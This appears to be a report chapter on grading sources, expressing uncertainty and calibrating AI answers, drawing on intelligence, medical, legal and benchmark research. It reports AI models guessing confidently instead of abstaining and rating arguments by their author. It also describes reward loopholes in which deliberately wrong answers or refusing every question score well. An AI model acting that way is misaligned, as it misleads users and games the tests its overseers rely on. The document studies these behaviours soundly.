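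Reuters tells its journalists to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and to give readers as much context and detail as they can about every source, named or not. They should label handout material with its provider, as in "Greenpeace Video" or "U.S. Army Photo", rather than just "handout", so that viewers know whose interests it might serve. Giving details about an anonymous source conflicts with the promise of secrecy. "An official who attended the meeting and opposed the plan" is far more useful to readers than "an official", but if only two people opposed the plan, the description may get one of them fired.

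### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. The code gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. These are the labels that the US Army used in the 1970s:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
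|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The two scales are separate because a good source can pass on a false rumour and a bad one can be right. But on the credibility scale, a 1 means that other sources agree, while 2 to 5 indicate how likely the information is to be true. If several sources repeat the same wildly improbable story, it isn't obvious which number to give.

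In practice, the letter and the number tend to match. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise in which fewer than half of the reports carried ratings. Of the ratings officers gave, 87% were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 alone made up 74%. Some matching is to be expected, because reliable sources are right more often. But an officer may give a report a 2 merely because its source is a B, and the reader would then count the same evidence twice.

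Samet tested the scales on 37 Army captains who were near the end of an intelligence course. He gave them a report's letter and asked how likely each number was, and then did the reverse. Ten treated the letter and the number as unrelated, which was also how Samet read the Army's manual. The other 27 expected an A to go with a 1, a B with a 2, and so on. The majority were arguably more sensible, because officers can judge two things separately and still find that they usually agree. More worryingly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

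Samet also asked the captains how likely a report with each code was to be true. On average, they gave a probability of 0.75 to an E1, a report from an unreliable source that other sources confirm, and 0.38 to an A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source. A drop of one level in credibility lowered their estimates about as much as a drop of two levels in reliability.

The captains ranked the codes in much the same order but assigned the labels very different probabilities. "Fairly reliable" meant anything from 0.40 to 0.80, and even "confirmed by other sources" ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. Samet had excluded 12 officers because some of their answers were incoherent, so the spread in the whole group was probably wider.

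Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. The two groups read the codes in much the same way, perhaps because only 62% of the analysts said they knew the scales. The analysts rated A5 information as less likely to be accurate than E1 information, but more trustworthy.

### Grading medical evidence

Medical researchers grade a whole body of evidence instead of a single source. Reviewers using a system called GRADE rate the quality of the evidence about one outcome of a treatment, such as whether a drug shortens hospital stays, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high. Observational studies start at low, because patients who get a treatment in ordinary practice may differ from those who don't.

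Reviewers then raise or lower the rating for stated reasons. They lower it if the studies have serious flaws, contradict each other, address the question only indirectly or give imprecise estimates. They also lower it if they suspect that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. *Core GRADE 4* (2025), a guide in *The BMJ*, says that a collection of small, industry-funded studies should raise that suspicion. It also lets reviewers consider a higher rating for well-conducted observational studies that find a large effect.

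Suppose several randomised trials find that a painkiller works, but most of the patients knew which drug they were taking, and there were too few patients for a precise estimate. A reviewer who takes off one level for each problem would rate the evidence as low.

Reviewers often disagree about these steps. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced reviewers apply GRADE independently to the evidence in three reviews. Agreement on the overall ratings was 0.44 for one review and 0.18 for another, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. In the third review, the pair gave the same rating 58% of the time. The disagreement arose partly because some reviewers saved "very low" for questions with no evidence at all. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* looked at several such tests and reports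 somewhat better agreement on overall ratings, from fair to substantial.

Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page says that ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people who make them, so some disagreement is inevitable. GRADE handles disagreement better than the Admiralty code because it encourages reviewers to write down their reasons. If a doctor sees that the evidence for the painkiller was rated down a level because patients knew what they were taking, the doctor can restore that level if they think this hardly matters. An officer who receives a B2 can't make a similar adjustment, because the code doesn't include the reasons for the rating.

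### A score for the sources that AI systems cite

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) grades AI systems' answers to questions about political news, including the sources they cite. The researchers, most of them at the company Forum AI, interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judge such information, and turned the interviews into written guidelines. Other specialists then tried the guidelines on sample answers, and the researchers revised the wording until agreement stopped improving.

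Raters first classify each cited source as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial content or informal. They then decide whether it is a media organisation whose editorial independence suffers from state control. A fixed algorithm converts both judgments into a score from 0 to 100. The paper doesn't give the weights, so readers can't tell how many points a source loses when it is flagged for state control.

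Specialists who had not helped develop the guidelines applied them to about 150 new examples. Their agreement, measured on a scale like the one for GRADE, was 0.83 on the type of source and 0.69 on state control. Because the sample was small, the true figure for state control could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.83. A senior expert resolved disagreements.

An AI judge built on GPT-5.2 grades sources at scale. It scored 0.75 out of 1 against the experts' final answers on the type of source, counting all six types equally, and 0.95 on state control. The 0.95 is good evidence that the judge can apply Forum AI's idea of state control, but the idea itself is still open to dispute.

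The guidelines count Al Jazeera as state-controlled, along with Russia's RT and China's CGTN and Xinhua. They exempt the BBC, NPR, PBS and Deutsche Welle as state-funded broadcasters with editorial independence. Flagging Al Jazeera is defensible, since Qatar's government funds it and Qatar is a monarchy. But many people would trust its reporting on an election in Brazil more than its reporting on Qatar's ruling family, and the flag applies equally to both. The flag does not apply to official records on a government's own website.

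Readers can look up whether a state funds a source, but deciding whether the state controls it takes judgment. Once that judgment is averaged into a score of 81.5, readers who see only the score can't identify the judgment or dispute it.

The score does not yet deduct points for fabricated sources or for sources outside their area of competence, though Wilde and colleagues plan to add both deductions. It also excludes answers that cite no sources. The news story about the Velm would presumably count as journalistic and lose no points for repeating a company's press release.

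A system can easily misreport an excellent source. Among the four systems tested, the ones with better sources did not give more accurate answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average source score, 81.5, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3 on sources, and 91.1% of its answers had no false claims. Claude's longer answers had more room for error, but its error rate per claim was also about five times as high. The comparison should be read with caution because the judge that checked the claims was partly built on GPT-5.5 itself, and the human experts often disagreed about which claims were false (0.39 on the same agreement scale).

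### When the author should matter

AI systems also grade sources without being asked. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1. Each argument carried an organisation's name, which Loi varied while keeping the text the same.

GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about AI and national security an average score of 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. An argument about AI and civil rights scored 0.74 and 0.72 with the same two attributions. The model probably marks an argument down when the supposed author would not normally make it, since a general preference for Republicans would have produced about the same gap for both arguments.

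GPT-4o and an evaluation system called Jev showed only small effects of this kind. Loi didn't test the arguments without an organization's name attached, so it is unclear whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or College Republicans' raised it.

An unexpected source can also raise an argument's rating. In an earlier and less controlled test, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an anonymous argument for loosening Germany's limit on public debt at 0.65. It rated the same argument at 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. The model's explanation was that the economic case must be strong if it had overcome his ideology. But the model lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit when that argument was attributed to a Social Democrat, because her party usually wants more public investment.

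Loi contrasts two policies for cases like these. Under the "Platonic" policy, a system judges the argument and ignores the author. That is right for a mathematical proof, which anyone with enough skill can check. But most of what AI systems read is testimony, meaning claims they can't check, so the author is part of the evidence. A tobacco executive who admits that smoking is dangerous deserves more belief than one who denies it, because the admission goes against the executive's own interests.

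Loi therefore prefers a "Liberal" policy, under which a system may take the author into account if it explains how and applies the same reasoning to every side. The system must also assess separately the quality of the argument, the credibility of the source and the chance that the source said it. GPT-6 Sol might reasonably rate it unlikely that CODEPINK wrote the argument about national security, but that doesn't make the argument weaker.

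Two systems could follow the Liberal policy faithfully and still reach different ratings. Loi accepts this drawback and leaves the design of an audit to future work. A supporter of the Platonic policy could instead write detailed rules for when a rating should take the author into account. Loi doubts that anyone could write enough of them, because how much a speaker stands to lose by disagreeing with their own group varies so much from one setting to another. An auditor can at least test whether a system keeps its rating of the reasoning separate from the author's identity, as Loi asks, by changing the author's name and checking whether that rating stays the same.

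Models also tend to accept what sources say about themselves. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models wrong answers to arithmetic problems. All nine adopted a wrong answer more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", although the user's claim was the only evidence that a calculator had been used. A website can similarly call itself an independent institute without being one. A system that describes a source should therefore look for what others have written about that source.

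A biased rating does not always lead to a wrong answer, though. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated the same text about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label credited it to their own source, but they corrected every wrong answer in the comparison, whatever its label.

### A list of trusted outlets or a description

The easiest way for a developer to handle source quality is to list trusted outlets and have the system prefer them. A program can check the list almost instantly, which makes it practical in training, and a new propaganda site can't get onto it by calling itself an institute. The list also protects the many users who will never think about where an answer came from.

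But a list treats everything an outlet publishes alike. A respected newspaper sometimes reprints a press release, and a small local paper may have the only reporter who saw the Velm overflow. A new or specialist source starts with no standing, however good it is. If the developer misjudges an outlet, the mistake affects answers on every subject, and users may never learn that the list exists. A model rewarded for citing listed outlets would also have a reason to cite a famous newspaper's summary instead of the obscure report behind it.

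Describing a source leaves more work to the reader than grading it does, and the description only helps if the reader knows how to use it. "Funded by the government of Qatar" is useful to someone who knows Qatar's interests in the story, but other readers may take it as a warning or learn nothing from it.

A sensible compromise is for an AI system to use grades internally, to decide which pages to open first, and to describe to the reader whatever about the source matters most for the claim. For example, it could give the death toll on the Velm as "14 people, according to a report that the national emergency agency published nine days after the flood." The date matters most here because searchers may have found more bodies since. For a claim about the cause of the flood, the reader most needs to know about the dam company's motive.

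An auditor can check whether a description is true by looking up who owns an outlet or when a report came out. It is harder to check whether the system picked the right facts. If a claim about a dam came from the firm that runs it, describing the source as "a company based in the region" would be accurate but would leave out the firm's connection to the dam.

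## Stating uncertainty and separating evidence from inference

A good source description helps readers decide how far to trust a claim, but it doesn't show how sure the speaker is. The AI system in the flood example said another such flood on the River Velm was "unlikely" next year, which is too vague for someone thinking of buying a house on the riverbank.

### Words for probabilities

US intelligence analysts must choose from a fixed list. Under ODNI's analytic standards, a statement of likelihood has to use one of two sets of terms:

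| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Readers who see "likely" and "probable" in the same report may think they mean different things. ODNI therefore discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of terms and requires those who do to add a disclaimer.

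On this scale, the flood forecast means a chance of 20% to 45%, which should put off most house buyers. If the river has reached that level once in 50 years of records, the chance is closer to 2%, and the right term is "almost no chance".

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, had proposed a scale like this decades earlier. In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. A State Department official asked what the phrase meant, and Kent put the odds at about 65/35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he proposed five terms between impossible and certain, each with a number and a margin. "Probable", for example,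 meant 75%, give or take about 12 points.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, uses overlapping ranges. "Likely" means 66% to 100% and "very likely" means 90% to 100%, so anything very likely is also likely. The three scales often give the same probability different names. (The table uses the IPCC's main terms and picks the narrowest that fits.)

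| Probability | ODNI | Kent | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | almost no chance | almost certainly not | very unlikely |
| 15% | very unlikely | no term | unlikely |
| 30% | unlikely | probably not | unlikely |
| 58% | likely | chances about even | about as likely as not |
| 92% | very likely | almost certain | very likely |

Intelligence reports and climate reports define "likely" differently, so an AI system that reads both could easily copy the word from one into an answer where the user expects the other meaning. It should include the source's probability range along with the word.

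### What readers make of the words

Most readers have never seen any of these scales. Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. In every language tested, people's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers moved closer to the intended meaning when the researchers printed the numerical range beside each probability term.

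Numeric ranges help readers most when they appear beside the term. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested ODNI's terms on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official range 32% of the time on average with no guidance, and 66% when the range appeared in brackets straight after the term. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the term, made little difference. A developer who publishes a probability scale on a help page should therefore not expect it to change how users read the answers.

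Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded the probabilities in 888,328 forecasts about world events to the midpoints of verbal categories, including those that intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained information. This is evidence for stating probabilities as numbers, which many analysts dislike because numbers seem to imply more precision than anyone has.

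### How likely, and how sure of that

ODNI also lets analysts state their confidence in a judgment, which is different from the likelihood that an event will happen. Confidence depends on how good the grounds for the judgment are, including the amount and quality of the sources, the logic, and how well the analyst understands the subject.

If you toss an ordinary coin, the chance of heads is 50%, and you can be very confident in that figure. If a stranger hands you a bent coin, you might also say 50%, but with low confidence. Nine heads in ten tosses would barely change your estimate for the ordinary coin but would change it a lot for the bent one. So a reader who can wait or collect more evidence has more reason to do so when confidence is low.

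Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. If an analyst writes, "We have moderate confidence that a flood is unlikely next year," some readers will take this as a weaker version of "unlikely" and raise their estimate of the chance of a flood. Under the rule, the analyst would have to write something like, "A flood is unlikely next year. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because the gauge has only eight years of readings."

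The IPCC does combine likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. Its 2021 report, for example, gives 2.5 °C to 4 °C as the likely range for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and adds "high confidence". That works for readers who know the IPCC's definitions of both terms. Most chatbot users won't know them, so ODNI's approach of keeping the two separate is safer for a chatbot.

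ODNI also expects analysts to explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what developments would change it. For the Velm, a wet autumn that filled the reservoir behind the dam might be such a development. Knowing this helps a reader who has to decide now but can change the plan later.

### Information, assumptions and judgments

Under another of ODNI's standards, analysts must keep three kinds of statement apart:

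- Information is what the sources report.
- Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument.
- Judgments are conclusions that analysts draw from the information, their analysis and their assumptions.

If an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap in the information, the analyst must state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. This would have made the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes look quite different. The information was that Iraq had bought tubes with the same dimensions as those in its declared rockets. The assumption was that Iraq was lying about their purpose, and the judgment was that they were for enriching uranium. A reader who saw all three could have asked how much of the judgment would still hold if Iraq were telling the truth about the tubes.

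An AI system could set out the flood forecast in the same way. The information is that the river has reached this level once in 50 years of records. The assumption is that next year will resemble those years. That assumption fails if the climate is getting wetter or the dam company changes how it runs the reservoir. The judgment is that there is almost no chance of another such flood next year.

The boundary between these categories is not always clear. "The flood killed 14 people" looks like information, but it also depends on the agency's judgment about which deaths to count, such as that of a man who had a heart attack while moving furniture upstairs. The system need only treat the figure as information about the agency's count, because going through every judgment behind every source would make answers far too long.

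### Courts, laboratories and newsrooms

Courts set a standard of proof, which is how sure jurors must be before they decide in a party's favour, rather than asking jurors to report a probability. In most civil cases, the claim has to be more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and judges generally refuse to put a number on that. When the American judge Jack Weinstein surveyed his colleagues on a federal court in New York in 1978, those who gave a figure put it anywhere from 76% to 95%. The verdict also doesn't show how sure the jurors were. They return the same "not guilty" for a defendant they think is 60% likely to be guilty as for one they think is innocent.

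Scientists usually give a range around an estimate and often draw it as an error bar on a graph. A common choice is the 95% confidence interval. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. If records show one flood in 50 years, the best estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 11%. A forecaster who gives only the 2% leaves out how uncertain it is, since 50 years of records are too few to estimate the chance of a rare event precisely.

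Other error bars cover one standard error on either side of the estimate, which makes them about half as long as a 95% interval. Belia and colleagues (2005) found that many researchers who had published in scientific journals misread both kinds, so a graph should always be labelled with the kind it uses. Neither kind allows for a faulty instrument, so if the gauge on the Velm reads too low, the whole interval will be too low.

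Journalists rarely give probabilities, but they tell readers what they don't know. The BBC's editorial guidelines ask staff to be open about the gaps in their knowledge and to avoid unfounded speculation. After a disaster, many newspapers print a list of what is still unclear, such as how many people are missing. An AI system can do this even if it can't reliably produce a probability. For example, it could add to its answer about the Velm, "I found no figure for people still missing."

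### Calibration and the Brier score

Readers can use a stated probability only if the system is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts claims into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, so a perfectly calibrated system scores zero.

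Good calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 50 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 50%. The second gives 50 answers a confidence of 90%, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 10%, and five of them are right. Both systems have a calibration error of zero, but only the second system's confidence levels help a user decide which answers to rely on.

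The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s, can tell the two apart. For one claim with stated confidence *q*, it is

(*q* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score for a set of claims is the average, and lower is better. The first system scores 0.25, because every answer is off by 0.5. The second scores 0.09. A system also can't improve its expected score by stating a confidence it doesn't hold. If it is 70% sure, saying 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 1.0 gives 0.30.

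### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They trace such answers partly to the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. They estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage.

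Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so guessing raises its average score even when *p* is tiny. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for saying "I don't know". A developer who picks the model with the best scores will tend to pick one that guesses. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises its average score whenever the search finds nothing.

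Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question, with these scores:

- 1 point for a correct answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- minus *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer

If a model's confidence in its answer is *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain, while one that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer.

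This resembles the reasoning behind standards of proof. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure of guilt. At that threshold, the formula also deducts 10 points for an error.

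Stating the threshold matters because the right level of caution depends on the test and the user. Someone playing a quiz wants the model's best guess, but a patient asking about a dose doesn't. An evaluator can also raise the threshold *t* and check whether the model abstains more and makes fewer errors.

The scheme penalizes all errors equally, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. An answer of 15 for the death toll on the Velm would lose as many points as an answer of 1,400. The scheme also allows the system only to answer or refuse. If the system states a calibrated probability instead, users can apply their own thresholds.

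### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state such probabilities. It gave each answer with a confidence *q* from 0 to 1, and the reward was

correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score.

If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, while stating 1.0 gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. In general, stating the true probability *p* gives an expected reward of *p*², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability accurately.

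The correctness term is essential. With the Brier term alone, the honest answer would have an expected score of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score a perfect 0. Some earlier training methods that rewarded only calibration had this loophole. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common measure, brings the loophole back even with the correctness term. An honest answer with 50% confidence would have an expected score of about −0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

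Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the text provided often left the answer uncertain. They compared the resulting model with one given ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers.

| | Ordinary training | Calibration reward |
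|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six unfamiliar sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on the unfamiliar sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Before any of this training, the model's calibration error on the unfamiliar questions was 0.40, so ordinary training made it worse. The calibration reward halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. A model that is overconfident by that much is right only 59% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

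Most of the improvement came from the calibration reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that the model wrote before stating its confidence. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error on the similar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without any analysis, and it used fewer than half as many words.

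Two of their other results show why calibration error alone isn't enough to judge a system. A simple add-on that estimated the ordinary model's confidence from its internal state reduced the error to 0.10 on the similar questions, but its estimates hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, a model that first practised on another model's written analyses of uncertainty was better calibrated on unfamiliar subjects than one that hadn't (an error of 0.18 against 0.25), but less accurate (43.8% against 50.9%).

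A user given a single confidence figure also doesn't learn what else might be true. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the reward to several candidate answers, each with its own probability. For a feverish patient who was coughing up blood, their model listed tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. On a set of medical cases, its lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate answers from a model trained to give one, but its first choice was right less often, at 43% against 55%. For the cause of the Velm flood, a list that included both record rainfall and a late opening of the dam's gates would help readers more than a confidence figure for rainfall alone.

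Training of this kind needs questions with known answers, though, and nobody may ever settle what caused the flood.

### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests whether models abstain from questions they can't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The model can't search and is told to answer only if it is confident. A grader model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per ton. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

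Two of the measures bear on guessing:

- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The net score subtracts one point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. The hallucination rate is roughly how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly.

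Models have improved a great deal. In November 2025, only three of 36 had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version that drops the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and answers 79% of questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

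But Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model, still guesses often. Its scores imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrong, or 57% of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. So it is possible to make a model that seldom guesses, but some developers have chosen not to or haven't managed to.

The guessing rate doesn't always fall as models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also guessed more (72.6% against 63.6%), which left their net scores level. Eight days later, it reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra.

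The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Suppose two models each give 120 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. If the first gets 790 right, its rate is 120 out of the 210 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 57%. If the second gets 500 right, its rate is 120 out of the other 500, or 24%. Yet 19% of the answers the second model gives are wrong, compared with 13% for the first, even though its lower hallucination rate makes it look far more careful. A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs the percentage of given answers that are wrong.

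The test also counts toward a score that developers care about, Artificial Analysis' main index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted, since guessing can now lower a model's score in a well-known ranking, although the instructions don't state a threshold.

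However, the formula can lower a model's score when the model learns more. Suppose the model with 790 right answers learns the answers to ten questions it used to abstain on. Its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 57% to 60%, because the same 120 errors are now a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. If the index simply adds the two weighted parts, the model's score falls by about 0.04 points.

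### Hedging everything

A system could technically comply with all this by putting "may" in every sentence or printing a notice under each answer that AI makes mistakes. It would never overstate its confidence, but it would be nearly useless.

Intelligence analysts are also tempted to hedge, because nobody can disprove a claim that something "may" happen. ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and to state how likely an outcome is, what form it would take and when it would happen.

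Some scores reward excessive caution. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question in the original AA-Omniscience test would have come fourth out of 36 on net score. The most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions. On the current version, LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate the company lists, at 8%. A model that small is unlikely to know many answers, so it probably gets its low rate by declining most questions.

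As models learn more, refusing everything becomes a worse strategy, and it would now put a model 67 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. But at a threshold of *t* = 0.9, where each error would lose 9 points instead of 1, Claude Fable 5.2's present answers would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and the model that refused everything would win. That would be the right result if users needed 90% certainty and Claude Fable 5.2 ignored an instruction to provide it.

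An auditor can also compare how often a system hedges when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 answers right, and hedges 10% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Then 14 of its 22 hedged answers are wrong, compared with six of the other 78, so the hedges help a user decide which answers to check. If it hedged 30% of both groups, its hedged answers would be no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

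This comparison doesn't detect vague answers. A system that isn't sure of the Velm death toll can say that "a number of people" died, which is true and needs no hedge. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance how precise the answer should be, as Artificial Analysis does when it asks for one decimal place.

Open-ended answers have no single reference answer, so the auditor can look at whether the hedge is specific to the case. "Floods are hard to predict" would fit any river. A more specific hedge is "The river has reached this level only once in 50 years of records, so the chance could be well below 2% or as high as 11%", which a reader can check.

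## Showing that the method behind a claim is reliable

Gauge records can show whether the Velm has flooded this badly only once in 50 years, but a reader who doubts the gauge needs other evidence, such as a log of engineers' checks against the true water level. Breath-alcohol machines, DNA tests and expert judgment all produce claims that rest on a method instead of a document, as does an AI system when it answers from memory or makes an inference.

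### How judges test an expert's method

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The expert needs suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the expert must also show that, more likely than not, the testimony:

1. will help the judge or jury
2. rests on sufficient facts or data
3. comes from reliable principles and methods
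4. applies those principles and methods reliably to the facts of the case

The rule has included the words "more likely than not" only since 2023. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had left these questions to the jury, when the judge should have settled them before the jury heard the expert.

The tests grew out of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1993. Two families blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier research on patients. The lower courts had rejected this evidence because scientists did not generally accept such methods. The Supreme Court made general acceptance just one of several factors for a judge to weigh:

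- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

Judges can weigh these factors as they see fit and, in some cases, should consider others. The appeals court reconsidered the testimony of the families' experts under the new approach and excluded it again.

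A sound method can still be wrong for a particular case. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony, because one could infer too little from those mice about a grown man with a much smaller exposure.

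Courts accepted forensic experts for decades without knowing their error rates. Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 fingerprint examiners pairs of prints with known answers. The examiners declared a false match in 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints and missed 7.5% of the true matches. A study in Miami found many more false matches. Allowing for chance, the president's science advisers concluded in 2016 that the false-match rate could be as high as one in 306 based on the first study and one in 18 based on the second. A juror told that two prints match would want to know which study's prints were more like the ones in the case.

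### What scientists disclose

Readers of a scientific paper can't cross-examine its authors, so journals ask for enough detail about methods to let another team repeat the study. Many now ask for the data and computer code too, but compliance is patchy. Gabelica and colleagues (2022) asked for the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share it on request, and received it for only 122. Trisovic and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 code files that researchers had deposited in a public archive. On the first attempt, 74% of the files stopped with an error, and 56% still did after some automatic code cleanup.

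Reporting checklists are meant to make authors disclose more. The best known, CONSORT (1996), lists what authors should report about randomised trials, such as how they assigned patients to treatments and which outcomes they had planned to measure. Turner and colleagues (2012) pooled 50 evaluations of its effect, covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was in reporting whether the staff enrolling patients could foresee which treatment the next patient would get. In endorsing journals, 45% of trials described this adequately, against 22% elsewhere.

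The CONSORT checklist probably helps, but more than half of the trials in endorsing journals still left out something basic. Better journals may also have been more willing to endorse it, which could explain part of the difference between endorsing journals and others.

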